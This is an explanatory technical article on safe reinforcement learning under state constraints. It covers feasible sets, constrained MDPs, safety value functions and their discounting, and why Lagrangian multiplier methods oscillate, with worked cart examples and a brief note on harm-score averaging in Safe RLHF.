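# Safe reinforcement learning under state constraints: why optimising a policy directly against the constraints is often unstable or infeasible

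## The problem: earning reward while never entering a forbidden state

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, such as a car or a robot, receives a numerical score for each moment, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that scores highest. In safe reinforcement learning, there are also states the system must never enter, whatever the score, such as a collision, a fall or flight below a minimum altitude. Most of the difficulty arises because a system can be in an allowed state now but have no way to avoid a forbidden one a second later.

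The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as a car's position and speed. The *action* u is whatever the controller can choose, such as how hard to brake. The *dynamics* are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where k counts time steps. A *policy* π is a rule for picking an action in each state, now usually a neural network whose weights change during training. Each step gives a reward r(x, u), and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The *discount factor* γ is usually slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

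Many algorithms train two networks, an *actor* and a *critic*. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this division as the basis of much of deep reinforcement learning. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from a particular action in that state, and training moves the actor towards actions with better estimates. These estimates are poor early in training, and the actor spends a good while learning from them.

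A function h of the state x defines which states are forbidden. A state is acceptable if h(x) ≤ 0 and forbidden if h(x) > 0, in which case h(x) is the size of the violation. A *state constraint* requires h(x) ≤ 0 at every step, not just on average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only once the glass is on a stable surface. Letting go too early violates the constraint even if the robot held the glass well for the previous minute.

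### Safe now, already lost

The standard test case is the double integrator, which models a cart on a straight track with position p and velocity v. The controller sets the cart's acceleration u between −1 and 1 and must keep |p| ≤ 1, so h = |p| − 1. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward −min(|p − 2|, |p + 2|), which peaks at p = 2 and p = −2, both outside the permitted range. The reward therefore increases as the cart approaches either limit and keeps increasing after the cart crosses it, until the cart reaches the peak.

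Suppose the cart is moving to the right, so v is above 0. The most the controller can do is brake at full strength, u = −1. Speed then falls by 1 per unit of time, and the cart stops after a time v. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/2 and comes to rest at p + v²/2. If that point is at or before 1, the cart can stop and stay there for ever. If it lies beyond 1, nothing helps, because any gentler braking stops the cart even later. For v above 0, then, an acceptable start can stay acceptable only if

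p + v²/2 ≤ 1,

and for a cart moving left the mirror image holds, −p + v²/2 ≤ 1.

At p = 0.8 and v = 1, the cart satisfies the constraint by a margin of 0.2, but even full braking from the first instant carries it to 1.3. It crosses the limit after about 0.23 time units, still moving at 0.77, and no controller can keep the eventual violation below 0.3. At the same position with v = 0.5, full braking stops the cart at 0.925, within the limit.

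The *safe set* contains every state where h(x) ≤ 0 now, while the *feasible set* contains every state from which at least one policy can keep h(x) ≤ 0 forever. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) defines both sets this way, calling the second the largest feasible set. Its example of a state that is safe but not feasible is a fast car too close to an obstacle. Control theorists also call the feasible set the largest control-invariant set, because from any state inside it some action keeps the system inside. The sets differ because actuation is limited. If a cart had unlimited brakes, it could stop instantly anywhere, and the two sets would coincide.

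Each policy also has its own feasible set, the states from which that policy stays safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) starts from this set. It can be much smaller than the set of states from which some policy could stay safe. A cart that only brakes at half strength needs a distance of v² to stop, so it stays safe only where p + v² ≤ 1, although harder braking would keep it safe when starting from many other states.

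If p and v are drawn independently and uniformly from [−1, 1], 1/12 of starts are infeasible, or about 8.3%. The possible starts form a square of area 4. For a given v above 0, the infeasible positions run from 1 − v²/2 to 1, a strip of width v²/2. Adding up the strips from v = 0 to v = 1 gives an area of 1/6. The leftward-moving starts contribute another 1/6, so the total infeasible area is 1/3, which is 1/12 of the square. For the half-strength braker, the fraction doubles to 1/6. Zhang and colleagues drew 4,096 starts in this way and counted 350 infeasible ones, compared with an expected 341. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 18 in either direction.

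A perfect controller would thus break the constraint in about one run in twelve on this test. A controller with a 9% violation rate could be nearly perfect here, but on another distribution of starts the same rate could mean that it breaks the constraint from easy starts. The rate is hard to interpret without separating feasible starts from infeasible ones, as Zhang and colleagues do.

A policy can also violate the constraint from a feasible start. Suppose the cart starts at rest at p = 0. The best plan that satisfies the constraint is to reach the edge as fast as possible and stay there. The cart accelerates fully for one time unit, reaching p = 0.5 with v = 1, then brakes fully for one time unit and stops at exactly p = 1. From the switch onwards, it moves along the boundary of the feasible set, with no slack. If the policy switches a tenth of a time unit too late, the cart is at 0.605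 with a speed of 1.1, and it will stop at 1.21. It doesn't cross p = 1 until about 0.45 time units after braking begins. Every action in that interval was correct, so a learner that attributes the violation to the actions nearest to it will blame the wrong ones.

### The problem in full

Written out, the task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σₖ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ) ], where uₖ = π(xₖ) and xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),

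subject to h(xₖ) ≤ 0 for every step k = 0, 1, 2, … and every start x₀ in the set X₀.

E is the average over starting states. Each action must stay within the system's limits, such as |u| ≤ 1. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) states the problem in essentially this form.

The objective is an average over starts, but the constraint is not. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes this as a basic mismatch between reinforcement learning and safe control. A learner that samples its starts from a distribution practises mostly on the common ones, and can fail badly on rare starts from which a better policy would have stayed safe. If weather varies between runs, for example, a driving policy trained mostly in sunshine may drive poorly in snow with little effect on its average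 score.

One fix is to train against the worst start instead of the average one, but this works only if every start in X₀ is feasible. So and colleagues give the example of a snowstorm so extreme, and an initial speed so high, that no driver could keep the car's grip on the road. If X₀ includes such a start, every policy has the same worst result, so comparing worst results no longer favours good policies over bad ones. One in twelve of the cart's starts is also infeasible. Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both split the problem. From a feasible start, the policy maximises return under the constraint, and from an infeasible one, it minimises the largest violation. This seems the right formulation, though it requires a way to tell which starts are feasible.

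Another difficulty is that the constraint must hold at every future time step from every starting state, and a computer can check only finitely many of these conditions. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when too few time steps are checked. Its example is a car that approaches a fixed obstacle, can brake at up to 10 m/s², and is penalised for braking. The car's feasible set has the same shape as the cart's. At speed v, the distance to the obstacle must be at least v²/20 metres, which is 5 m at 10 m/s and 20 m at 20 m/s. The planner controlling the car enforced the constraint only for a fixed number of 0.1-second steps ahead. With a short horizon, some runs that began inside the feasible set still ended in a crash, because the planner delayed braking until the obstacle came within its horizon, and by then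 the car could not stop in time. With ten steps, the region from which the planner stayed safe almost matched the feasible set. A system that takes longer to stop needs a longer horizon, and the designer may not know how much longer.

Knowing the feasible set would avoid this problem, since a controller that stays inside it at the next step can also do so at every later step. The cart's feasible set has a formula, but only because the best evasive manoeuvre is obvious. In general one has to compute the set numerically on a grid of states, and So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit of such methods at about five continuous state variables. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points and a five-variable system needs 10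 billion. So and Fan test their own method on an F-16 fighter jet model with 17 variables.

A learner also cannot simply determine the feasible set from its experience because, as So and colleagues point out, experience can confirm that a state is feasible but not that it is infeasible. If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run from a state proves that state feasible, provided the run ends somewhere the system can remain, such as with the cart at rest. An unsafe run does not prove the state infeasible, because a better policy might have stayed safe.

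The dynamics are often unknown, and small errors in modelling them matter most where the reward gives the strongest incentive. If the cart's brakes deliver 0.8 instead of 1, the stopping distance becomes v²/1.6, and the manoeuvre that parked the cart exactly at the edge now overshoots by 0.125. Random disturbances make the problem worse, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and almost no system subject to it can be guaranteed to stay safe for ever. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows such noise, but guarantees only that, with high probability, expected cost stays within a limit.

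### Two ways of going about it

Most methods train one policy on reward and constraint together. Some use a fixed penalty, replacing the reward with r(x, u) − β·max(h(x), 0), where the designer picks the weight β by hand. Others use a multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training, raising it while violations exceed the permitted limit. Still others allow only policy updates that are estimated to keep violations within the limit, or switch to reducing violations whenever the limit is exceeded. Much of this work uses the constrained Markov decision process framework, which limits the expected total cost rather than constraining the state at each step.

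The opposite route is to prove some region safe beforehand and correct every action that would take the system out of it.

Yun and colleagues argue that direct methods often do well in experiments but give no guarantee for the resulting policy, while proofs of safe regions become impractical as the number of state variables grows and tend to produce overcautious behaviour. Hao and colleagues add that multiplier updates can be unstable in practice. These criticisms come from the introductions of papers that each propose a rival method, so they deserve some caution until the experiments support them.

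### Violations during training and violations afterwards

"Never enter a forbidden state" does not specify when the rule starts to apply. Training produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy must satisfy the constraint, from safety during training, where every policy in the sequence must satisfy it.

The second demand is far stricter, because a policy starts out with random weights. In Yang and colleagues' braking example, the policy learned after 10 iterations was safe only from a small region of starting states, and fast cars crashed. By iteration 10,000, the safe region was close to the best possible. Early crashes like these only use some computing time in a simulator, but they would be real if the policy were trained on a road.

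Wendl and colleagues work on the stricter version, in which reward may be poor during learning but the safety limit must hold in every episode. Their algorithm cannot start without a cautious policy that already meets the limit under every model of the dynamics consistent with the initial data. It falls back on this policy whenever the learner's next action looks too risky. Yu and colleagues explicitly aim for the weaker version, safety after convergence. Their method commits more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

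Researchers also have to choose which policy to treat as final. For the cart, Zhang and colleagues trained each method for 2,000 iterations, compared the policies saved at iterations 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000, and evaluated the safest of the three. This is a reasonable way to choose a controller for use, but it gives a method whose violations rise and fall late in training three chances to be saved at a safe point.

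## How a rule for every state is turned into a quantity a learner can optimise

A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to improve a single number, usually an average over many runs. The requirement h(xₖ) ≤ 0 is an infinite list of conditions, one for each step k, so the designer has to reduce it to a quantity that a critic can estimate. The most common reduction changes the requirement, so a policy that fully satisfies the new version can still violate h(xₖ) ≤ 0 at some steps.

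### The constrained Markov decision process

Most papers trace the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It attaches a cost c(x) to each state and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₖ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ) ] subject to E[ Σₖ γᵏ c(xₖ) ] ≤ d.

The number d is the *cost limit*. For a state constraint, the usual cost is an indicator, with c(x) = 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) instead uses c(x) = max(h(x), 0), so that larger violations have a higher cost. In both cases, expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so a second critic can learn it in the same way that the first learns return. This convenience probably explains much of the framework's popularity.

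The CMDP sums violations over time, discounts the later ones, averages the total over runs and compares the result with a limit. Each of these steps can allow a policy to violate the rule in some states.

Without discounting, the constraint limits the sum of costs over an episode. With an indicator cost, which is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps lets the policy spend 2.5% of its time in forbidden states. Yu and colleagues object that a low total over a whole drive doesn't help when a collision takes a single step. An indicator cost also ignores severity, so 25 steps just past the limit add as much to the sum as 25 steps far past it. The cost max(h, 0) accounts for severity, but it scores one step 2.5 metres past the limit the same as 25 steps 10 centimetres past it.

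Averaging over episodes also hides how unevenly the unsafe steps are spread among them. Nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 also average 25, so a policy meets the limit even if it is in forbidden states for a quarter of every tenth episode. The bad episodes may all begin from one rare kind of starting state.

Discounting gives late violations less weight than early ones. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for about 0.0066, so about 150 of them equal one violation at the start. A policy that stays safe for 500 steps and then spends 500 in forbidden states has a discounted cost of about 0.65. This policy satisfies a limit of 1 and has a lower discounted cost than one that violates the constraint only at the first step.

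The limit is hard to choose. Yu and colleagues say that a suitable value depends on engineering intuition and differs from task to task.

The CMDP still suits quantities that accumulate, such as fuel or wear. A state constraint can handle these too, as Yu and colleagues point out, if one adds the remaining budget to the state and requires that it never fall below zero. A budget can enforce a rule for every state only in a special case.

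### When a limit of zero restores the rule

The special case is d = 0 with a cost that is never negative. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, and the same holds for the average over runs. Discounting doesn't change this, because every weight γᵏ is positive. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call this version a hard-constraint CMDP.

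The equivalence holds only for starts that the initial distribution can produce. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* by requiring zero cost from every start in the distribution's support. If training never starts the cart above a speed of 0.5, zero expected cost is no evidence that the policy is safe from faster starts. One in twelve of the cart's starts is infeasible, and no policy can achieve zero expected cost when the distribution includes such starts.

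A learner can only estimate the cost, which also creates a numerical problem. If the critic's estimate is off by 0.01, it cannot be used to tell a perfectly safe policy from one that will violate the constraint in 500 steps. Relaxing the limit to d = 0.01 permits a single violation at any step from 459 onwards. But if the limit is exactly zero, no policy can have a cost strictly below it, which causes problems for multiplier methods (covered in a later section).

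Language-model training shows why the condition that costs cannot be negative matters in practice. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that applies the CMDP to reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards helpful answers while keeping the average harm score at or below 0. These scores can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, the answers to two prompts score −10 and +5, so the average of −2.5 satisfies the constraint even though the second answer is harmful. Their alternative, rectified policy optimisation, constrains every prompt separately, and in training it replaces negative scores with 0 before averaging. Starting from Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF reached an average score of −12.5, but 9.4%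 of the answers still scored above 0. Rectified policy optimisation cut this to 3.9%. GPT-4, judging answers to a largely different set of prompts, was much stricter and rated 51% of the answers safe for Safe RLHF and 72% for rectified policy optimisation. The per-prompt method therefore helped, but it fell far short of guaranteeing a safe answer to every prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of harm scores relative to a reference model, because an average can miss rare catastrophic answers.

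Another option is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that a run contains any violation at all:

P( h(xₖ) > 0 for some k ) ≤ δ.

In the example of ten episodes, the probability of a violation is 10%. For a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode it is 100%, although both policies have the same expected cost. An episode with a violation has an undiscounted indicator cost of at least 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected cost. Limiting the expected cost to 0.01 therefore ensures that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, while a limit of 25 gives no such guarantee. Chance constraints usually need a fixed time horizon, because an independent risk of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps, and the chance approaches 100% as the horizon grows. Some methods limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure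 called conditional value at risk. For the worst tenth of the episodes in the example, it is 250.

### The safety value

A different approach is to record the worst moment of a run instead of the total. The *safety value* of a state x under a policy π is

V(x) = maxₖ h(xₖ), where x₀ = x and uₖ = π(xₖ).

If V(x) ≤ 0, the worst moment is acceptable, so every other moment is too. A long safe stretch cannot make up for one violation. V*(x) is the lowest safety value that any policy can achieve from x, and the feasible set is the set of states where V*(x) ≤ 0.

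For a cart in the right half of the track and moving right, V* = p + v²/2 − 1. At p = 0.8 and v = 1, V* is 0.3, which is the overshoot that no controller can prevent. At the same position with v = 0.5, V* is −0.075, so a gap of 0.075 remains if the cart brakes fully. The sign of V* therefore indicates whether the cart can stay within the limit, and its size indicates by how much it can clear the limit or must exceed it. In Yang and colleagues' braking example, the value is in metres. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m from the obstacle, has a value of 5 because it needs 5 m more to stop.

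The safety value obeys a recursion,

V(x) = max{ h(x), V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. Suppose that h takes the values −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 along a run and then stays at −0.3. Working backwards, the safety values are −0.3 for the last state and 0.2 for each of the three before it. The first state already has a value of 0.2, two steps before anything goes wrong, while h itself is still at −0.4. For the best policy, the recursion becomes V*(x) = max{ h(x), minᵤ V*(x′) }.

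A controller that picks the action with the lowest V*(x′) is safe wherever safety is possible, but it ignores the reward. It would steer the cart away from the edges, where the reward is highest. Yu and colleagues observe that a policy needs to take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set and can pursue reward in the interior.

The grid methods mentioned earlier compute V* by solving a partial differential equation, a technique called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The recursion resembles the update that trains an ordinary critic, but using it to learn V* from experience, without a grid, can fail because it has more than one solution. For example, a cart parked at p = 0 has h = −1 forever, so its safety value is −1. Its next state is the same state, so the recursion becomes V = max{−1, V}, which V = 7 also satisfies. If the critic's initial estimate is 7, the update leaves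 it at 7. The update is not a *contraction*, meaning that it does not reliably shrink the gap between two different estimates.

Fisac and colleagues proposed the usual remedy in 2019, in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the recursion to

V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), V(x′) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends now and only the present h counts; otherwise, the larger of the present h and the future value counts. With this discounting, −1 is the only solution for the parked cart, and at γ = 0.99 each update removes 1% of the error. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value.

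This recursion is still standard. Li and colleagues use it, as do Xue and colleagues and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026).

### What the discount does to the feasible set

The discounted value mixes the present h into the worst future h, so it never exceeds the true maximum. If the critic has converged exactly, the estimated feasible set includes every feasible state, but it may also include infeasible ones, which is the dangerous kind of error.

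The size of the error depends on how far away the violation is. Suppose that h stays at −m for N steps and then peaks at H. Applying the recursion N times gives

V = −(1 − γᴺ) m + γᴺ H.

This is above 0 only if γᴺ > m/(m + H). If the violation is as large as the margin that precedes it, γᴺ must exceed one half, which at γ = 0.99 means at most 68 steps. With 0.1-second steps, the critic does not detect such a violation if it is 7 seconds away. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound of the same form, with an extra term for errors in a learned model of the dynamics, and can show that the value of an infeasible state is positive only for a large enough γ.

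With time steps of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the discounted value makes a cart moving at v = 1 appear feasible up to about p = 0.63, although the true boundary is at p = 0.5. Between the two, no controller can keep the cart within the limit. Over the whole square of starts, the discounted value wrongly accepts about a fifth of the infeasible ones. At γ = 0.999, the apparent boundary moves to 0.52 and the share falls to about 2.5%, but each update removes only 0.1% of the error, so learning needs roughly ten times as many updates. The dilution depends on the number of steps, not elapsed time, so a designer who halves the time step has to replace γ by its square root to keep the same boundary.

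How far ahead the critic can detect a violation also depends on how the designer encodes it. Keswani and colleagues, following earlier work, set h to −1 in every safe state and 25 in every unsafe one. By the formula above, at γ = 0.99 this lets the critic detect a violation up to 324 steps ahead, compared with 68 if unsafe states had h = 1. However, h no longer measures distance, and because the threshold of 0 is so near the bottom of the range from −1 to 25, an estimation error of about 4% of the range is enough to make a completely safe state look infeasible. Xue and colleagues instead reduce how far ahead the critic has to look, by having a language model write a stricter cost function that also marks states near a violation as unsafe.

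One recent proposal changes the form of the discount. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, complain that earlier methods had either a contraction or the correct feasible set, but not both. They multiply each future value by a positive discount before taking the extreme. They work this out for reaching a target and note that avoidance is analogous. In the notation used here, it gives

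V(x) = maxₖ γᵏ h(xₖ) = max{ h(x), γ V(x′) }.

Multiplying by γᵏ does not change a number's sign, so a violation gives a positive value however late it occurs. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their operator is a contraction. In their numerical experiments, the boundaries agree with those from Hamilton–Jacobi solutions.

However, over an infinite horizon the discounted margin of a safe run also shrinks towards 0, so every feasible state has a value of exactly 0. A violation of 0.3 that lies 500 steps ahead gives a value of 0.002. The sets are correct in exact arithmetic, but a neural network's estimates may not be accurate enough to distinguish 0.002 from 0. A finite horizon restores some margin for safe states, but the margin is small if the horizon is long.

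When the next state is random, the safety value can become an average again. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, average the safety value over possible next states before comparing it with the present one. If the next state has a 10% chance of a value of 1 (unsafe) and otherwise has a value of −1 (safe), the average is −0.8, so the present state can look safe despite the 10% risk. Xue and colleagues more cautiously take the worst prediction from several learned models. Rao and colleagues prove that their converged policy stays safe at all times, but their experiments with neural networks still found a small number of violations.

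### Comparing the candidates

In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues call such quantities *feasibility functions*. A feasibility function F takes a state and is at or below 0 exactly when the policy stays safe from that state onwards. The term also covers functions that describe an invariant region directly, such as control barrier functions. Three feasibility functions reduce the whole future to one number. In the table, c is the indicator cost and N is the number of steps until the first violation.

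| Function | Definition | Recursion | Value if no violation ever occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value | Σₖ γᵏ c(xₖ) | c(x) + γF(x′) | 0 |
| Safety value | maxₖ h(xₖ) | max{h(x), F(x′)} | the largest h on the run, at most 0 |
| Constraint decay | γᴺ | c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γF(x′) | 0 |

The choice of function would hardly matter for identifying the feasible set if its values were exact. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that only the location of the feasible states counts, not the function's values there. The choice matters a good deal when the values are learned. Suppose that h is −1 everywhere on a run except at step 500, where it is 1. At γ = 0.99, the cost value and the constraint decay function are both 0.0066, which is barely on the correct side of zero, while the discounted safety value is −0.99, which is clearly on the wrong side. If the violation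 is only 20 steps away, all three are well above 0.

The safety value has an advantage that does not appear in this example. If h measures a distance, it rises as the system approaches the limit, so the critic gets a useful signal before the first violation. An indicator cost is the same for a run that misses an obstacle by a centimetre and one that misses it by a kilometre. Yang and colleagues prefer the safety value for this reason when h is continuous. The safety value loses this advantage when the data contain only a yes-or-no label for each state, as in Keswani and colleagues' setting.

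A training method can use any of these functions in two ways. It can require F(x₀) ≤ 0 for the policy being trained. Training can then still reach the largest feasible set, but F changes with every update, and the learner usually has to estimate the new values from runs of an older policy. Or it can hold the previous policy's F fixed and require F ≤ 0 at the current state and the next one. This confines the new policy to states from which the old one was safe, although a suitable sequence of updates can enlarge that region until it fills the feasible set. Both ways impose one condition per state, so some methods, including Yu and colleagues', learn a separate multiplier for each state, whereas the ordinary CMDP needs only one.

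## Why adjusting the penalty during training makes reward and cost oscillate

A penalty on constraint violations needs a weight. If the weight is too small, the policy gets more reward by breaking the constraint than by keeping it, and if it is too large, the policy gives up reward for no benefit. The right weight depends on the task, the cost limit and the units of the reward, since multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the right weight by 10. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, quote an earlier statement that finding this weight "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". Most algorithms therefore adjust the weight while the policy trains.

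Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The CMDP asks for the highest J_R subject to J_C ≤ d. The *Lagrangian* combines the two,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where the weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Training alternates between two updates:

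θ ← θ + η ∇L(π_θ, λ)

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α (J_C(π_θ) − d) }

Here θ is the policy network's weights, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to θ, and η and α are step sizes. The second rule, *dual ascent*, raises the multiplier while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. If the limit is zero, the rule can never lower the multiplier, a problem the next section covers. The usual deep-learning version is PPO-Lagrangian, which combines dual ascent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy.

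### The smallest example

The simplest constrained problem is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1. The number x stands in for the whole policy and is both its return and its cost. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1), which has slope 1 − λ in x, so the updates are

x ← x + η(1 − λ), λ ← λ + α(x − 1).

They leave both numbers unchanged only at x = 1, λ = 1, which is the solution.

Suppose training starts at x = 1 with λ = 0. With no penalty, x rises above the limit, which makes λ rise. When λ reaches 1, the penalty balances the reward and x peaks. But x is still above 1, so λ keeps rising and pushes x back down. When x returns to 1, λ is near 2, and the excess penalty drives x far below the limit. The multiplier then falls, reaches 1 when x is at its lowest, and continues to 0 as x climbs back to 1, where the cycle repeats.

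With equal and very small steps, the cycle never dies out. If z = x − 1 and w = λ − 1 are the distances from the solution, then z′ = −w and w′ = z, where the prime is the rate of change. The squared distance z² + w² changes at the rate −2zw + 2wz = 0, so the pair (x, λ) circles the solution at a constant distance.

Steps of finite size make this worse. If both updates use the old values and a step size of 0.1, the new squared distance is

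(z − 0.1w)² + (w + 0.1z)² = 1.01 (z² + w²).

The distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps. A run that starts 0.5 away is 0.82 away after 100 steps and has circled the solution a little more than one and a half times. Eventually λ hits its floor at 0, which stops the growth but not the cycling. If the multiplier update uses the new x instead of the old one, the distance stops growing, but the swings still don't shrink.

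With unequal step sizes, the path is an ellipse. If λ is off by 1 from its correct value when x crosses the limit, the violation peaks at √(η/α), and one loop takes about 2π/√(ηα) steps. Making the multiplier's step size α a hundred times larger reduces both the peak violation and the number of steps per loop to a tenth.

Return and cost are straight lines in this example, which is the least stable case. If the return curves downwards, the curvature damps the oscillation. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, finds that a return with curvature a and a cost with slope c oscillate only if α/η > a²/4c². With a = c = 1, they oscillate whenever the multiplier step is more than a quarter of the policy step. When the multiplier step is 100 times the policy step, Baelde's decay rate implies that each swing is still about 75% as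 large as the one before.

### Adding friction

Dual ascent responds to the sum of past violations, and a sum takes time to build up and time to unwind. One remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the current violation as well. Let λ = I + K(x − 1), where I accumulates violations exactly as λ did before. With step sizes again equal and small, z′ = 1 − I − Kz and I′ = z. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

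z″ + Kz′ + z = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction K. At K = 0 the swings never shrink, and for K between 0 and 2 they shrink in proportion to e^(−Kt/2). At K = 2 the violation decays as fast as it can without oscillating, and above 2 it decays more slowly. With K = 1 and steps of 0.1, about 1% of the initial distance remains after 100 steps, whereas plain dual ascent increased it by 64%.

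A quadratic penalty in the policy's objective has exactly the same effect. Take

L = x − λ(x − 1) − (K/2)(x − 1)²

and go back to ordinary dual ascent for λ. The slope in x is now 1 − λ − K(x − 1), so z′ = 1 − λ − Kz and λ′ = z, and the same damped equation follows. This combination is the *augmented Lagrangian*. The multiplier remains necessary because a quadratic penalty alone would settle at x = 1 + 1/K, which satisfies the constraint only in the limit of infinite K.

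Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the augmented Lagrangian to deep reinforcement learning. They prove that a finite penalty weight is enough for the augmented problem to have the same solutions as the constrained one. Their penalty starts slightly inside the limit, by a margin of λ divided by the penalty weight, so it acts before a violation occurs. When a simple robot had to drive to a goal past hazards with a cost limit of 25, their method reached a return of 23.6 at a cost of 24.3. A competing method with a proportional term in the multiplier reached 11.3 at a cost of 24.8. But the 95% intervals on those costs were ±19.7 and ±30.0, so the experiment gives little evidence of how precisely either method controls cost.

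### The multiplier as a controller

The proportional term comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They noticed that dual ascent is what engineers call integral control, and that the multiplier in their training runs lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the circular example. They replaced it with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, the type found in many industrial machines:

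λ = max{ 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ }.

Δ is the current excess cost, J_C − d, and I is the running sum of past excesses, never allowed below zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last iteration, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P = K_D = 0, the update reduces to dual ascent. The integral term is necessary because the excess is zero at the solution, but the multiplier usually is not.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals and incur a cost when they touch hazards. With a four-legged robot and K_I = 0.01, dual ascent produced large swings in cost at each of four cost limits from 50 to 200. Setting K_P = 1 damped the swings and kept the return high. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

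Raising K_I in plain dual ascent made the swings smaller and faster, as the formulas for the ellipse predict, but the return eventually fell. At K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes from one iteration to the next, so the policy could rarely learn the task without interruption. Adding a proportional term kept violations low and returns good over a wide range of K_I. This robustness is probably the term's main practical benefit, since nobody knows the best K_I in advance.

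The right gains still depend on units, because multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing every gain by 10. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training curves then hardly changed across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Lagrangian methods owe much of their good theoretical reputation to a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that constrained reinforcement learning has *zero duality gap*. For each λ, the highest value of L over all policies is an upper bound on the best return achievable within the limit, because any policy within the limit has L ≥ J_R. Zero duality gap means that the lowest of these bounds equals that best return.

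The small example also has zero duality gap. L has no upper bound in x for any λ other than 1, and at λ = 1 it equals the optimal value, 1, for every x. Yet dual ascent circles the solution for ever. Baelde points out that the theorem concerns the value at the optimum, not the stability of the search for it. Even the right multiplier would not identify the right policy here, since every x then gives the same L.

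This degeneracy also occurs in CMDPs. Suppose only two behaviours are worth considering, a fast one with return 10 and cost 50, and a slow one with return 4 and cost 0. The cost limit is 25. The best policy chooses each with equal probability, which gives an expected return of 7 and an expected cost of 25. The fast behaviour maximises L when λ is below 0.12, and the slow one does when λ is above it. Dual ascent therefore alternates between them, and the final policy has a cost of either 50 or 0, depending on when training stops.

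Dual ascent controls the average cost over training. Each update gives λₖ₊₁ ≥ λₖ + α(J_C(πₖ) − d). Summing over n updates, the average excess cost is at most (λₙ − λ₀)/(αn), which shrinks towards zero as long as the multiplier stays bounded. But half the policies in that average may be far over the limit, so a low average does not ensure that any one policy obeys a rule that must hold in every state.

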